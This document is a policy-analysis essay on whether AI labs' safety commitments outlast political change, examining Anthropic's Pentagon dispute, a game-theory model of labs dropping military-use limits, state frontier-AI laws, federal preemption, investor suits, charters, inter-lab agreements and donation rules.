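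Anthropic's structure, in particular the trust behind its board, might help explain why the company refused the Pentagon, but the same structure was in place two days earlier, when the company narrowed its promise to pause. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI had this arrangement both when it loosened its promises and when it tightened them.

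We have too little evidence to judge how stock-market listings affect safety commitments. Selling shares to the public could make a lab avoid making promises that might halt its products, but it could also make the lab keep its promises more carefully, because investors can sue over misleading statements. The two labs whose parent companies had been listed for years behaved differently in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge and Meta published its first safety framework.

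### Are the labs in a prisoner's dilemma?

In the Miami Herald essay *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory argues that military contracts put AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by abandoning cooperation whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If Anthropic keeps its limits and OpenAI drops its own, OpenAI gets the contracts and a lasting advantage. Neither can be sure the other will keep its limits, so both drop them. Gregory says the government deliberately maintains this dilemma through its incentives.

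Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the labs value their limits and how harshly the government punishes a lab that keeps its limits when the other drops them. Suppose two labs compete for a $200 million contract. If both keep their limits or both drop them, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected $100 million. If only one drops its limits, it is certain to win. The second column of results adds an expected $200 million punishment for a lab that keeps its limits when the other doesn't.

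| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | Limits worth $60 million, no punishment | Limits worth $150 million, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | $160 million | $250 million |
| Keep | Drop | $60 million | –$50 million |
| Drop | Keep | $200 million | $200 million |
| Drop | Drop | $100 million | $100 million |

If limits are worth $60 million, each lab does better by dropping them, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the labs would drop their limits even if they trusted each other completely. If limits are worth $150 million and a lab is punished for being the only one to keep them, each lab does best by copying its rival. Both would then keep their limits if they trusted each other, but the fear that the other will drop its limits could be enough to make them drop their own.

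Gregory calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the emphasis on uncertainty fits the second case better. The employees' letter also fits the second case better. It said the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A credible joint promise would be enough to protect the limits in the second case but not in the first.

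Without the punishment, a lab that valued its limits at $150 million would keep them whatever its rival did. The government can therefore create the dilemma by punishing a lone holdout, which supports Gregory's claim about incentives. But Anthropic held out even after the Pentagon threatened it and while other companies were negotiating, so on these numbers it must have valued its limits at more than $300 million. Gregory's other example, the data analytics company Palantir, is weak evidence of a dilemma. Palantir built its business around government surveillance and military data, so it probably gave up little by accepting the government's terms.

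The main reply is that elected governments, not private companies, should set limits on military use. Duffy criticizes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic but agrees that a company's terms of service should not determine how a country uses AI in war or surveillance. Duffy says Congress should decide that. Pentagon officials said the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared.

The reply makes a strong case about who should have the final say, but it is a weaker defense of what the Pentagon did, because Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" without a vote by Congress. By Duffy's account, lawmakers had done little more by the February deadline than send a letter from four senators urging both sides to keep talking. A company that declines to sell a product for a particular use also doesn't stop the government from buying it elsewhere. And if the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic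 feared, the company's two limits would not have restricted the military in practice, although officials could still object to them on principle.

A law limiting military use would also remove the dilemma, since no lab could win a contract by offering to ignore it. Gregory is less hopeful and argues that an authoritarian government can use safety rules to force companies to obey. The Commerce Department's order in June showed that a government can use its power over AI exports against a single company, though officials said they acted because of the risk.

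### What six companies can show

The record covers five labs and Microsoft. Microsoft's code of conduct is still a draft, so only its political strategy can be compared with the others'. Six companies would be too few to reliably distinguish a pattern from chance, even if the results were perfect. If officials favored three companies and disfavored three, and only the disfavored three dropped a certain promise, chance alone would produce that match 5 percent of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. That is right at the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

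The effect of politics is hard to test because Anthropic is the only one of the six companies that the administration has treated as an opponent for long. If exactly one company behaved differently from the rest, there would be a one in six chance that it was Anthropic even if politics had no influence. Counting more commitments doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic's 12 coded commitments all come from the same managers, facing the same rivals.

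Six companies are still enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Anthropic's refusal shows that disfavored labs don't always give up their limits, and OpenAI's pauses show that favored labs don't always relax theirs. Documents can also establish how a particular change came about, as the Commerce Department's letter does for Anthropic's promises in June. But six cases can't show how often such things would happen among labs in general. Rost also compared six cases and concluded that so few support "pattern identification, not causal inference".

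Anthropic also differs from the other labs in ways unrelated to its standing in Washington. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought the race to build powerful AI was too reckless, and it has marketed itself on safety ever since. Either fact could explain why it kept its military limits, and no comparison among these six companies can separate the effects of those facts from the effect of its politics.

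## What makes a safety commitment outlast a change of political fortune?

A safety commitment is most likely to survive a change in political fortune if someone outside both the company and the current administration can enforce it. State laws come closest. They require large labs to follow their published safety frameworks, but they let a lab rewrite its framework and do little to protect limits on military use. Investor lawsuits, company charters and agreements among labs could fill some of the gaps. Governments can also change their rules so that political favor is worth less to a company.

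### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, requires these developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, protection of model weights and the risks of using their models internally.

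The words "comply with" make a lab's promises in its framework legally binding. If Larkfield, the invented lab, promised four weeks of testing in its framework and gave testers four days, California's attorney general, and no one else, could sue.

But Larkfield can also change the framework. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A new chief executive could apparently cut the four weeks to three days, release a model under the new rule and explain the change afterward. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. The law required only that it publish the new version and its reasons, which it did.

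The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The lab in an earlier example gained $10 million by skipping its promised tests, so it would still be $9 million ahead even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. However, a court might find several violations, and a lawsuit would also embarrass the lab.

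New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the regulator can also write further rules, a broad power that California's agency lacks.

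Both states define an incident narrowly. Most categories in the definition require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California.

Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits can help uncover breaches that an attorney general would otherwise not know to sue over, and a lab can't cancel them as it could evaluations it arranged voluntarily.

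Having three enforcers makes political protection harder to get. If each attorney general had a 20 percent chance of acting on a violation, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 49 percent. But their decisions may not be independent, because all three states lean Democratic and a lab that Democrats liked might get lenient treatment in all of them.

The laws do much less to help a lab that wants to limit how the government uses its models. All three exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a developer. If a lab's framework ruled out a use that its Pentagon contract required, the contract would take precedence.

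### Could Washington remove the state laws?

Congress could override the state laws by passing a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes other methods the Trump administration has tried. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws that conflict with them. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

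A state may also weaken its own law before a court rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mainly cover these subjects, although "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. In November, Trahan called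 instead for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. That version has a better chance now because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

In some ways the bill is stronger than the state laws. The July text, *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier, who must judge at least every six months whether the developer's framework is adequate. Under SB 53, a lab with a weak framework only has to follow it. Fines under the bill could reach $1 million per violation per day.

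The bill would also give the administration more control over enforcement. State attorneys general could sue over violations of the verification rules, but not while the US attorney general had a case against the same company over the same violation. A state case already under way would pause, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. This is presumably meant to spare companies duplicate lawsuits, but an administration could protect a favored lab by filing a weak case and settling it cheaply.

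The bill would also benefit a disfavored lab. It lets a cabinet secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only with a written finding that sets out the facts. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no tests to support its decision.

### Investors and charters

A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for what it tells investors about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. No official has to approve the suit, so the company's allies in the White House can't stop it. Anthropic's November 2026 filing, which disclosed that the company had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, is the kind of document that creates this liability.

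Investors' claims can be much larger than the state fines. Suppose a lab sells $50 billion of shares, and they fall by 1 percent when investors learn that it skipped tests described in its offering documents. The buyers could claim up to $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum for one violation. Most such cases settle for a small part of the claimed loss.

This liability applies to false statements, not weak policies, so a lab can drop a promise if it tells investors. Its lawyers may also advise it to keep its promises vague. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive violated the company's ethics code, shareholders sued over the code, and a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, partly because the code was aspirational. Investors also have nothing to sue over if breaking a safety promise makes the share price rise.

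A charter mainly settles who makes a company's decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Shareholders can amend a charter only by vote. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust behind its board without the trustees' consent. The February 2026 rewrite showed that this arrangement doesn't protect any particular promise.

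Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring after the company accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release. These conditions can be enforced by an official outside the company and protect safety more than an ordinary charter does, but only if the committee uses its power or the attorney general insists that it do so.

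### Agreements among labs

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise over time. An agreement like this could outlast a change of president because no official has to sign it. It would also ease the competitive pressure that labs have given as a reason for loosening their promises.

The labs would need a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The labs could agree not to go below a certain score without stronger safeguards.

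Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

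Any lab could also leave the agreement, and one that never joined could overtake the rest. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department enforces that law, so an administration could threaten every member if it disliked the agreement, or only the labs it disliked.

### Making political favor worth less

Lithuania banned corporate political donations in 2012. A study by Audinga Baltrunaite, cited by Titl and Geys, found that the ban cut donors' chance of winning government contracts by five percentage points relative to non-donors. Suppose donors' chance fell from 30 to 24 percent while non-donors' fell from 20 to 19. The one-point fall among non-donors probably reflects something that affected both groups, such as a smaller budget, so the ban would account for the other five points of the donors' six-point fall. This comparison would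 overstate the ban's effect if donors' chances would have fallen more than non-donors' even without it.

This is some of the best evidence for any device in this section, because a researcher measured how the ban changed officials' treatment of companies. It is not direct evidence about safety commitments, but a lab has less to gain from pleasing politicians if donations win fewer contracts. Titl and Geys suggest that limits on donations should be tightest where officials have the most discretion, which probably includes the purchase of frontier models. A ban on corporate donations would not stop executives from giving their own money, as Brockman and Altman did.

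The United States has barred federal contractors from donating to candidates and parties since 1940, and a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban in 2015. Lincoln's *The Case for Requiring Federal Contractors to Disclose Their Secret Political Contributions*, written for Public Citizen, explains that the ban has a large gap, because election regulators generally apply it to Super PACs but not to politically active nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors. Anthropic announced its $40 million in gifts to such a nonprofit, but another company could give the same amount in secret.

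The Ohio utility FirstEnergy shows how much money can go undisclosed because of this gap. Its PAC openly gave $12,500 to the speaker of the state House. Prosecutors later found that the company had also sent about $60 million through nonprofits while seeking a $1.3 billion bailout for its nuclear plants.

Lincoln wants the president to order contractors to disclose such gifts. The next president could cancel the order in a day, and Congress has blocked the idea before. Fazekas and colleagues quote the 2018 federal budget bill, which barred agencies from making bidders disclose their political spending. Disclosure could also backfire by showing officials which bidders had supported their opponents. Publishing the information only after the agency awards the contract would reduce that risk.

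### Published contract terms

The government could also publish one set of terms on AI use and offer it to every lab. Officials then could not accept a limit from a company they liked and punish another company for the same limit. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Connected firms in Ecuador gained nothing when officials awarded contracts by lottery, and favoritism in US contracting was weaker in more independent agencies.

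Publishing the terms would help even if they differed, because outsiders could check OpenAI's claim that it won the protections Anthropic wanted. The government would have to publish later amendments too, since most large federal contracts change after signing. It could publish a general rule, such as one requiring a person to approve each attack, without revealing secret military operations.

Uniform terms protect safety commitments only as far as the people who write them want. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo already applies the same terms to all labs, and those terms remove every lab's limits. A statute would be harder to reverse than a memo and would give a lab a more secure legal basis than a retaliation lawsuit, on which two courts have already disagreed.

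The table compares the devices. The times are rough estimates, except for the 30 days in state law.

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety framework | The company | Same day |
| State duty to follow a published framework | State legislature, Congress or a court | Months to years |
| A particular promise in that framework | The company | Same day, with a justification within 30 days |
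| Statement to investors | The company, for the future only | Days |
| Charter | Directors and shareholders | Weeks to months |
| Agreement among labs | Any member that leaves, or antitrust authorities | Days, unless members must give notice |
| Ban on corporate donations | Legislature or a court | Months to years |
| Disclosure by executive order | The president or Congress | A day for the president |
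| Uniform contract terms | The official who set them, or Congress if they are in a statute | A day for a memo, months for a statute |

### Locking in bad rules

Durable rules can also make mistakes hard to correct. If a law had required Anthropic to keep its 2023 framework, the company would have been stuck with thresholds it later found ambiguous and perhaps with security standards that no company can meet. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws could also become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the rules won't cover those models. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

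Political opponents can use the same devices. A Congress that favored light regulation could override state laws with a weak national standard, and a later Congress might lack the votes to repeal it.

California and New York avoid much of this problem by setting the procedure and leaving the content to the labs. That also makes it easy for a lab to weaken a promise under their laws. As a compromise, the states could require a lab to publish the new text and its justification 30 days before a weaker promise takes effect, instead of up to 30 days after. Customers, staff and attorneys general would then have time to object while the old promise still applied. Labs would need an exception for emergencies, such as a safeguard that turned out to be dangerous, and someone other than the lab would have to decide what counts as an emergency.
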